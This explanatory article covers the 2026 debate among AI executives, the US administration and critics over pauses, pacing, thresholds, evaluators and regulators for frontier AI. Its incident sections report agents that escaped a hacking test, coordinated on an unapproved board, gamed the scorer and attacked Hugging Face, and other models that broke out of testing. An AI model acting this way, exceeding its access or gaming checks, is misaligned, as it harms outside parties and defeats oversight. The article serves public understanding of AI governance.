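# Who should set limits on frontier AI: the dispute between AI executives, governments and their critics

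## What is in dispute and how the dispute developed

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In late 2026 the term covers Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and usually Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. A bank that rents one of their models to answer customers' letters is not a frontier developer, nor is a start-up that adapts a smaller model to read X-rays. During 2026 the heads of several frontier developers publicly asked for limits on their own work and their rivals'. Other executives, President Donald Trump's administration and critics outside the industry objected, though not all to the same thing.

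In this dispute, a guardrail is any limit on how people build, release or use AI, whether a company or a law sets it. A chatbot's refusal to explain how to grow anthrax is a guardrail, and a law requiring developers to report accidents would be one too. The public argument mixes the question of what guardrails should limit with the question of who should decide on them. These are separate questions, because someone can want very strict limits and still distrust everyone who offers to set them.

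### What to limit

Limits on use are the narrowest. A law that barred lenders from refusing a mortgage solely on the basis of a model's output would rule out one use and leave the model on sale. A limit on release applies earlier. It might require a developer to show its security tests to an outside examiner before offering a model to the public. The company could still use the model internally, which matters more now that developers use their models to help build the next ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave this as the main reason AI progress has sped up since the summer of 2026, according to a Reuters round-up on TimesLIVE. Recursive self-improvement is the term for AI systems building their more capable successors, as when one model writes the code and runs the experiments that produce the next one.

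This is the reason for proposals to limit the pace of development. Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. For example, a developer might spend two extra months checking each new model before letting it help build another. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects progress to stay rapid under pacing, "but it should be slower than it otherwise could be", he wrote in a post quoted in an Associated Press round-up on Boston 25 News. Much of the safety work concerns alignment, the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers intend. If engineers ask a model to make a program pass its tests, and it rewrites the tests instead of fixing the program, the model is poorly aligned.

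Pacing AI development requires a way to tell when to slow down. Many proposals use capability thresholds, which are measured levels of ability at which further safeguards are required. For example, a developer might decide that once a model can break into a well-defended company network without help, only vetted customers may use it.

The last group of proposals would limit development itself. A pause halts the training or release of AI models, either for a fixed time or until a condition is met. A company can pause on its own, as OpenAI did in September 2026 when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models to do safety and security work, according to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026). Others want to ban one kind of system, superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all mental work. A program would qualify if it outdid every human at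 mathematics, law and military planning, but not if it did so only at chess.

### Who decides

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wants each company to decide for itself, arguing that every lab already has the responsibility and the incentive to train its models safely. The companies could also decide together. Musk has suggested that competitors take a week or two to examine one another's new models. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body, probably funded by the industry, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Self-regulation means that a company or an industry sets and enforces its own limits, as American film studios do with age ratings for their films.

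Companies that regulate themselves can still let outsiders inspect their work. An embedded evaluator is an outside examiner who works inside a company with access like an employee's, including an office, a badge and a company laptop. Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to admitting embedded evaluators. However, an evaluator can have extensive access without the power to stop anything.

A regulator could have that power. It might license developers, inspect them, or forbid a release. One worry about regulators is regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. For example, it would be capture if the largest airlines drafted a safety code too costly for any carrier with fewer than a hundred aircraft, even if the code also made flying safer.

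In the United States, Congress and the states can both legislate, so there is also a question of which should make the rules. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter. Suppose one state gave developers three days to report a serious accident, a neighbouring state gave them thirty, and Congress then passed a law that gave them ten. Full preemption would override both state deadlines. Floor preemption overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, so it would override the thirty-day deadline but leave the three-day deadline in force.

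Courts can also set limits through liability, the legal duty to pay for harm one has caused. If an AI system erased a hospital's records, the hospital might sue the developer for the cost of restoring them, which would warn other developers that they could face similar claims. Courts generally act after the damage is done, unlike a licensing agency, which acts beforehand. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip-maker Nvidia, wants the authorities to apply existing liability law before anyone writes new rules. Governments could also bind one another by treaty, as they do over nuclear material, where inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visit sites in member states. Trump has given a different answer, writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president.

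People's views on whether to slow down AI do not determine their views on who should decide. Zuckerberg and Altman agree that a lab should train its models no faster than it safely can, but they disagree about whether each lab should judge that alone. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, welcomes "deliberate pacing" but does not want "a handful of entities" to control it.

### From the 2023 letter to the summer of 2026

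Demands for a halt reached a wide public with *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published on 22 March 2023. The signatories, 31,810 by the Institute's count, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include every key developer. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Labs and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, with outside audits, so that any system that followed them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

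The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explains that the letter did not ask for a halt to all AI research, or to the use of systems already on the market. On the question of who decides, the signatories wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders", yet they addressed their request to the labs first and treated government action as a fallback. They also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point labs might need independent review before training new systems, and might agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories replied, "That point is now."

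Less than two months later, on 16 May 2023, Altman himself asked Congress for regulation. He told a Senate judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" and proposed a US or global agency to license the most powerful AI systems (PBS, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee*, 2023). He wanted developers to meet testing requirements before releasing a model. He said the United States should go first, "but to be effective we do need something global" (DW, *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony*).

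Six days later, in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), he and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever described what the global part might look like. They thought AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most fields within ten years. For that case they wanted "something like an IAEA": an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and restrict how they deployed their models. It would have authority over any effort above a set level of capability or computing power, and could watch for such efforts partly by tracking computing and energy use. Companies might adopt parts of the scheme voluntarily at first, and individual countries might then write them into law.

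The three also wanted the leading developers to coordinate. Governments could set up a single project for many of them to join, or the developers could agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, an idea that became widely known as pacing three years later. Below the threshold, companies and open-source projects would not need licences or audits of this kind. The three did not want to stop the development of superintelligence altogether, because they thought that would take something like a global surveillance regime, and even that might fail.

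By the end of May 2023, public proposals included a temporary halt, a licensing agency, an international inspectorate and an annual limit on the pace of AI development. Two of the people behind the last three ran a company that would be subject to them. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further, calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it had strong public support and there was broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably.

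### The agent incidents of 2026

Events involving AI agents brought these proposals back. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps by itself, running programs and sending messages. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when many of them got out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company through which developers share models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, and a week later said it was working with two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the agents had behaved.

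METR published that assessment on 26 August as *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher produced it after spending six days in all on OpenAI's premises. About 1,200 agents running in separate closed-off environments had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not approved. Roughly 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly. Earlier accounts had put the number at one or two, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and OpenAI confirmed the new figure.

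The agents were trying to cheat on the hacking test. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member of the team, wrote in a summary of the report that the agents found a general way of cheating within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept it. On this account, the attack on a real company was a by-product of the cheating.

The account comes from outside investigators, who reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from the exceptions they marked. But OpenAI had requested the investigation and limited it to the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted. The public therefore depends mostly on what OpenAI has chosen to disclose about the weeks before that. The company's own technical report, published the same day, went back further. According to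 Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several signs, weeks before the breach, that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments.

About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic announced that its models had also got out of testing environments and into the real computer systems of three organisations. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press a few weeks later, in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, that both companies had said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and guardrails.

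### Coxon's resignation and the statements that followed

Huamani's title refers to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he announced on X that he was leaving. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that people who build AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Huamani, more than 100 million people had seen the posts by the next day. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, and so had nothing to gain from the company's valuation.

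Headlines oversimplified Coxon's charge, which was that the safety work at both companies was inadequate for the pressure it was under. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* pointed out that he did not call the work a sham. He argued that researchers see the hazards but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not decide alone whether to develop such systems. NDTV's *AI could kill us all by decade end* reported his view that preventing a global race might take a temporary ban on improving what models can do.

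Anthropic's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, replied publicly and largely agreed. He personally estimated the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. But he thought the risk from present models was low, and was worried instead about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

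Four days after Coxon's post, Amodei published an essay calling for oversight and a slower pace, and Altman agreed within hours. On 29 September several labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) recounts reporting that by late November many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believed their companies could no longer safely release their most powerful internal models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones.

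On 30 November 2026, the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT, the heads of three frontier developers spoke out within hours of one another. In a second essay, Amodei asked Congress to make safety requirements binding on every developer. Altman and Brockman published a memo on shared standards. Altman also wrote on X that "we need limits on how smart superintelligence can get relative to people", in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) printed in full. Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, dismissed Amodei's plan as regulatory capture. On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

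## Executives who ask for binding limits on every developer

Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei concedes that this delay is small compared with the race among developers, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. American labs are usually only a few months apart, and sometimes six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A developer with a three-month lead can spend six weeks on safety work and still be ahead. If it spends six months, a competitor will by then be selling a more capable model. The public would gain little from the longer delay, because someone else would build the risky model anyway.

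In their memo of 30 November, *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman describe the same problem at OpenAI. They write that the company's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they now make safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". A rule that delayed every developer by the same two months would leave them in roughly the same order, so none would lose customers by obeying it.

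Amodei also makes an argument that would hold even if caution cost a company nothing. A frontier model can harm people who never bought it, as Hugging Face found in July, so careful developers cannot protect the public from a careless one. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes him as writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", since "the defection of one company" is enough to put the public at risk. Amodei wants compliance to be compulsory, as it is for makers of aircraft and drugs.

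Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still defends the "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a safety practice and its rivals copy it because job candidates and customers ask for it. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular practice to say so to the companies they turned down. But he admits that Anthropic's example has the most influence when it leads the field, and that a company in the lead also speeds the field up. A statute would at least not depend on Anthropic being ahead. The Substack commentator thezvi objects that, by leading, Anthropic draws its rivals into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and thinks the best safety practice on offer is still far from adequate.

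Amodei wants law to make it practical for companies to slow down, but he would not use it to stop development. He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build it safely ("if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop"). Only the first reason concerns rivals, so a pause that bound everyone would not remove all his objections. thezvi therefore wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties, and finds no explanation of why he believes safe development is possible.

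### What Amodei asked for in June and September

Until 2026, Anthropic had asked lawmakers mainly for transparency. It backed laws in California, New York and Illinois that make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains that while nobody knew what form the risks would take, detailed rules might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He thought this reason no longer applied because Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview had shown that a frontier model could threaten the security of banks and critical infrastructure, and he expected biological risks to follow soon.

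Amodei based his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft in the United States. A qualified third party would test every model above a set amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. If the results showed an unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the model's release. Amodei wanted to limit this power to the four dangers and to add protection against political favouritism.

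Anthropic published a detailed framework alongside the essay. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that it would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and that either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would publish a risk report at least every six months and report serious security incidents within 15 days.

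Under Amodei's June proposal, the state could keep a dangerous model off the market, but the developer could still train it and use it in-house. Amodei acknowledged that AI might one day resemble weaponizable nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments might then need harsher measures, but he did not think lawmakers should adopt them prematurely.

Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, for two reasons. First, he says recursive self-improvement has sped up AI progress since the summer, and that this could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI if nobody checks it. The second reason is the attack on Hugging Face, which hurt no one and did minimal economic damage. He fears that within six to twelve months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with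 a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. His forecast assumes that capabilities keep growing at something like the summer's rate while alignment does not improve.

Amodei saw little sense in a slowdown in 2023, when the open letter asked for one, because the models of that year could not act coherently or deceive anyone to much effect. Researchers would have had nothing to study with the extra time. He compares studying those models to investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Present models do cheat and deceive, which makes them worth studying, and he thinks that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The phrase "pacing the frontier" was already in use, and he links it to an open letter of that name by employees of AI companies.

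His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. They would check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Governments would have to help, because competition law may forbid some of these agreements.
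3. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify what the other was doing.

The steps need not come in that order. Amodei emphasizes the evaluators most because no company will trust a rival's promise to go slowly unless an outsider can check it, so the other two steps depend on them. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes reports on its models that run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei writes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this passage in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

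Anthropic took the first step on its own, Altman promised to match it, and Musk replied "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan.

### The five principles of November

The September plan did not specify who would enforce a slower pace on companies. In his November essay, Amodei proposed enforcing it by law and set out five principles that would apply to frontier companies but not to smaller ones.

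Anthropic had long supported compulsory risk assessments of models on sale. Amodei now wants one whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, covering the model's alignment, its security and how well the company can monitor it. Companies would also have to disclose serious incidents and share the sensitive details with evaluators or regulators. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were in a test and not on the market, which is a clear reason to assess models earlier. thezvi supports the requirement but doubts that anyone can write it in a way that unwilling companies can't game. He says Anthropic itself has already written one safety framework to satisfy California's law and kept another that it actually follows.

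Amodei keeps most of his June scheme for testing. Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, would test models for risks in biology and cybersecurity, for loss of control, and for other threats to national security. Under the June scheme, the government could have blocked only the commercial release of a model that failed. According to Stanton, Amodei's November version would also let it block internal training and internal use, under a well-defined administrative procedure that guards against arbitrary or secret decisions.

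The third principle would require every frontier company to admit embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access". In September this commitment was voluntary, and Anthropic hoped governments would impose it on the other companies. A law would also define what the access includes, which the companies that volunteered still negotiate themselves. Intellectual property has already complicated full access, as a later section describes.

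#### A wait before a model may build its successor

The speed limit on recursive self-improvement was not in the June essay, which treated automated research only as one of the dangers to test for. Diario TI explains that Amodei would let developers keep using AI to write code and run experiments. He wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which no human is involved. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a model significantly more capable than its predecessors to improve the next frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt. In a post reproduced in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), Amodei says he aims to make sure that humans "stay in the loop".

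If the wait starts when training ends, a model finished on 1 March could be used to develop its successor from 30 April at the earliest under a 60-day wait, or from 30 May under a 90-day wait. A developer that produced a much stronger model every four months would be unable to use its best model for this work between half and three-quarters of the time. Its staff could still design the next model with help from the previous one, so the rule would slow the use of AI to build better AI but not stop it. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day wait on itself, which Amodei admits is much shorter than the one he proposes for the law.

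Much depends on details that Amodei leaves open. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong nineteen days before his essay, works through several of them. Under this proposal, a developer gives an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights (the numbers it has learned in training). For a fixed period after that, the developer may use the model internally only for safety testing. The period would start at ten days and might rise to ninety. This is stricter than Amodei's rule, which would let a company use a new model for, say, its accounts. But developers could continue to train the model during the wait, because a ban on further training would give them a reason to submit fewer intermediate versions for testing. The proposal also penalizes a developer that declares a model too weak to need the wait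 and later finds that it was wrong. Amodei's rule would need a similar penalty, because a company eager to use its new model has an incentive to find that it is only slightly better than the old one.

#### Thresholds, and an agency to set them

Amodei's last principle is pacing. He would have the authorities block the training or use of a model that passes a capability threshold unless its safety has improved to match, an approach he prefers to capping computing power. For example, before training anything stronger, a developer whose model could break into well-defended networks might have to show that thieves could not steal the model's weights. Anthropic had already proposed in June to eventually replace its computing threshold with capability thresholds, arguing that dangerous models would take less and less computing power to train. Diario TI notes that Amodei suggests no specific values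 for the thresholds.

Amodei would leave those to a qualified agency, and names the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), part of the US Commerce Department, as a candidate. Three weeks before his essay, PBS News carried an Associated Press report, *AP sources* (2026), that CAISSI staff were informally reporting to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. CAISSI mainly tests and advises. Its independence would matter much more if it could halt a company's training run, because an administration could use that power against a developer it disliked, or spare one it favoured. The administrative procedure Amodei asks for is meant to prevent this, but he has yet to say what it would be.

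He attaches conditions to the whole package. Federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas. Compliance should not shield a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Export controls on chips should keep Chinese developers from using the delay to catch up. Diario TI, citing TechCrunch, contrasts the condition about the states with a draft bill of Anthropic's that became known in October and would have overridden state laws. Critics see such proposals as regulatory capture, a charge discussed in a separate section below.

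### OpenAI's proposal

Amodei asks whether a model's safeguards are good enough for what the model can do. In the OpenAI memo, Altman and Brockman argue that even if researchers built a perfectly aligned AI, people could still lose control of it if it were vastly beyond their understanding. A government minister would be in much the same position if she could not follow any of her adviser's reasoning, even if the adviser were loyal.

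The two therefore propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits could rise as safety techniques improved and human abilities grew. They also propose a series of capability thresholds, and a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each one. The first threshold would test monitorability, meaning whether people can still reliably follow what a model is doing, which has become harder as models have grown more capable. They leave society to decide how far AI should eventually exceed human intelligence. Altman wrote on X that this was "not a natural position for me to be excited about", in the post that NDTV Profit printed.

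OpenAI had called for mandatory national rules in September, so its leaders do not object to law as such. But the memo describes standards that developers share and mentions no regulator. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* points out that the memo does not specify where the first limit would lie, who would verify that labs respect it, or what would happen to a lab that did not. Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that an earlier OpenAI plan, published eight days before Amodei's June essay, specified preemption far more fully than the measurement methods, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of the scheme depended.

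In November OpenAI did at least propose a measure. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, put it forward in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* eight days before the memo, and the company published its own results, which competitors would not normally have been able to see.

### Perplexity

A language model reads a text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word, and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Perplexity measures how well it does this. The tester takes a text that the model has not seen in training, notes the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and calculates

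perplexity = exp( −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n )

where p₁ to pₙ are those probabilities and n is the number of tokens. In words, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. If a model gives every correct next token a probability of 1/4, its perplexity is 4: it is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely answers. A model that gives one token a probability of 1/2 and the next 1/8 also has a perplexity of 4, because the measure multiplies the probabilities together before it averages them. Lower is better, and a model that predicted every token with certainty would score 1.

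Pachocki reports log-perplexity, which is the average before the exponential. The perplexities in the table below assume natural logarithms, as is usual.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What appeared at that level, according to Pachocki |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | about 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | about 2.5 | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A recent model | about 0.76 | about 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
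| Still to come | 0.68 to 0.70 | about 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of a kind he cannot predict |

The differences look tiny, but Pachocki argues that models acquire surprising new abilities mainly by getting better at prediction during pretraining, the long first stage in which they learn from a huge body of text. Tests of particular skills go out of date as models master them, but he expects perplexity to remain informative. He also thinks AI systems could produce a rush of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, faster than work on monitoring could follow. He wants developers to agree on limits for perplexity and other measurements that none will pass until the industry reaches a specified milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a program reads the reasoning a model writes out before answering and looks for signs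 of misbehaviour.

#### Why it may fail as a legal threshold

A regulator who set a legal limit based on perplexity would first have to specify the text used to measure it. The same model scores better on ordinary computer code than on poetry because code is more predictable. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own internal codebase, which outsiders cannot inspect or use to test a rival's model. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has said the labs' scores are not directly comparable, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*, and Pachocki acknowledges that comparison is difficult.

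Tokenization, the way a model cuts text into tokens, also makes perplexity hard to compare across models. Suppose two models each give a phrase a probability of 1/256, but one cuts it into four tokens and the other into eight. They have predicted the phrase equally well, yet the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second a perplexity of 2. A regulator could correct for this by averaging over characters instead of tokens, though the choice of text would still matter. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, mentions a concern that OpenAI's own series may not account for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in which case even one company's models are not strictly comparable.

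A more serious weakness is that perplexity doesn't measure the capabilities a model gains after pretraining. Pachocki himself says that step-by-step reasoning makes models drastically more capable without lowering their perplexity. On OpenAI's graph, thezvi observes, GPT-4 differs little from GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. If governments had set a limit just below GPT-4's score in 2023, OpenAI could have stayed close to that limit until late 2025 while developing the reasoning models that accounted for most of the progress in those years.

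A perplexity score also does not show what a model can do. Two models with the same score could differ greatly in their knowledge of viruses if only one developer had removed that material from the training data. Pachocki admits that nobody could have told in advance which abilities would appear at which level, so a legislature that wanted to avoid a particular danger would have to guess which limit to enact. The scale may also become misleading as models improve. Text is never wholly predictable, so perplexity has a minimum, but its value is unknown. As scores approach it, smaller changes in perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in ability.

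A legal limit would also change how developers behave. At present they want their models' perplexity to be as low as possible. If a low figure meant they had to stop, they would prefer a test text on which their models did badly, and they could put their effort into the later stages of training, which the measure does not cover.

Perplexity still has advantages over the computing thresholds that governments have tended to use. A METR employee who writes as Tenobrus, speaking in a personal capacity, considers it a much better guide than computing power alone, because much of the recent acceleration comes from using the same computing power more efficiently. Amodei also welcomed it as a step towards a common measure, and Altman and Brockman want to use it alongside other evaluations. It might well serve as a warning sign, with a sharp fall in perplexity obliging a developer to undergo tests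 for particular dangers before continuing. But a company or court that questioned an order to stop would want stronger evidence than the perplexity score.

### Who could stop a training run

Suppose outside examiners find, halfway through a model's training, that the developer's security is too weak to keep thieves from copying the weights. Under Amodei's June proposal, nobody outside the company could intervene until it wanted to release the model. Under his September plan, embedded evaluators could report the problem, and the company would then decide what to do. His November principles would let a public authority order the company to stop, and the company could contest the order through whatever procedure the law set.

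Under the OpenAI memo, the company would be expected to stop voluntarily, provided that it had joined the shared standard and that the standard covered theft. Diario TI describes this as the central difference between the two proposals of 30 November, since OpenAI relies on an agreement among labs and Anthropic relies on the law. OpenAI's choice is odd, because Altman and Brockman base their argument on the disadvantage of being more careful than one's rivals, and an agreement that a rival can leave does not remove that disadvantage. Unless OpenAI intends the mandatory rules it called for in September to enforce the standards it proposed in November, its plan allows the defection that Amodei worries about.

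Hassabis's standards body could set binding limits only if the law required developers to join. Otherwise, a developer that disliked a ruling could resign. The body is modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that can fine or expel brokerages because federal law requires brokers who deal with the public to join and a government commission supervises the system. With a similar law, an industry-funded AI standards body could have real power over training runs, and could probably hire specialists more easily than a government agency can.

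Nadella's reservation about a handful of entities applies to most of these proposals, which would give the power to slow or stop development to a small group of leading labs, a body those labs fund, or a single agency. Amodei's principles would spread power somewhat, since states could set stricter rules and courts could award damages, but one authority in Washington would still decide whether to halt a training run.

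## Those who want each company to answer for itself under existing law

Zuckerberg, Huang, Sacks and Trump all oppose giving a new regulator that power, but for different reasons. Zuckerberg relies mostly on customers and Huang on the courts. Sacks fears that an agency would hold up useful products, and Trump talks mainly about beating China. Some of these reasons are in tension. For example, if the threat of lawsuits made American developers more careful, it would also slow them down, which is Trump's complaint about regulation.

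### A lab can slow down by itself

In 2026 Meta delayed the release of its Muse model for several months to work on safety and security. Zuckerberg gave this as his main example in a post on X on 15 September, three days after Amodei's first essay. "We didn't call for everyone else to do this before we would," he wrote (Thomas, 2026, *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*). Meta's AI division already uses independent evaluators in several areas, and Zuckerberg thinks other labs "can just do this too". He also wants companies to use most of their computing power for products for people instead of recursive self-improvement, and Meta has committed to this (Mathur, 2026, *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls*).

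Zuckerberg expects companies to take such steps because customers prefer safe products. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them," he wrote, as quoted in Kitson's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls* (2026). An accountant whose agent deletes files to finish a job early, for example, would look for another supplier. He repeated this argument later in the month, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

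Anthropic's experience gives him some support. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. Anthropic's newly listed shares rose 5 per cent on the day he announced the six-week training delay, according to the Bulgarian news report *Страх от загуба на контрол*. One day's trading is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not panic.

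However, customers punish only the misbehaviour they notice and object to. Suppose a user asks an agent for a rare dataset, and the agent breaks into a university's server to get it. The user gets the data and may never learn how the agent found it. The university bears the loss, but it was never a customer, so it has no business to withdraw from the company. Zuckerberg says such victims can sue, so his market argument also depends on the law.

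Meta's delay may also have been easier than a delay at OpenAI would be. In September its chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that alignment could limit Meta's growth "as we get closer to the frontier", which suggests Meta had not reached it. By late November Wang sounded less confident that labs could manage on their own. He wrote that a good outcome "likely involves the whole industry taking meaningfully different actions" from its default path, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

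### Sacks tells the labs to go ahead

Sacks answered Amodei's call for pacing with "go ahead". In a post on X quoted in Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate*, he told OpenAI and Anthropic that if superintelligence worried them, they could "agree not to build it". He admitted he could not see what they saw in their labs, and said he would support them if their unreleased models frightened them enough to slow down. But he told them to stop pretending they needed anyone's permission. In an interview with CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said, "If you can't control it, then don't do it."

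No law requires Anthropic to train another model, and someone who says that his product might kill everyone owes the public an explanation for continuing to build it. The labs answer, as they do about long delays, that a rival would build the system anyway. If one lab stopped, little would change except who leads, and if that lab was the most careful one, the public would be worse off. Senator John Cornyn, a Republican, made both points in a post quoted by Huang and Isaac in *Some in Silicon Valley are questioning the calls for an AI slowdown*. He wrote that developers who want to slow down "are free to do so", but that their competitors won't.

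Sacks replies to OpenAI and Anthropic in particular, "You are the ones setting it", meaning the frontier. If the two leaders slowed down together, nobody else could immediately take their place, though a rival would probably catch up within months. Both companies have kept releasing advanced models since September, so they have not tried a joint slowdown for long.

Sacks told CBS News that the risks are manageable and that developers who can't make their products safe should "step aside for people who can do that". Whether this would help depends on where the danger comes from. Anthropic's withdrawal would remove the danger if the company is frightened because it is bad at controlling its own models, but if nobody knows how to control superintelligence, the work would pass to people who worry less. The labs use this last point to justify continuing, but every lab can do the same, so five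 companies could all build something that each of them thinks too dangerous to build. This makes it a better argument for limits on everyone than for continuing without limits.

### What waiting for approval would cost

In August 2026 Sacks called a proposed AI standards body a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences. He predicted that models would have to wait for testing and that this would "slow us down horribly", since American regulators take years to approve new aircraft and drugs. The partisan website Freedom Bunker quotes him in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026).

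Delaying a useful model harms people. If a new model would help doctors catch a cancer earlier, a three-month wait for approval means three more months of late diagnoses. Zuckerberg's own decision on Muse shows that waiting can be worth it, so the objection has to be that an agency would judge badly when to wait. A company can hold back the one model that worries it and release the rest, whereas an agency would make them all wait. Officials also have a reason to be slow, because the public blames them for disasters they let through but rarely for useful products that arrive late.

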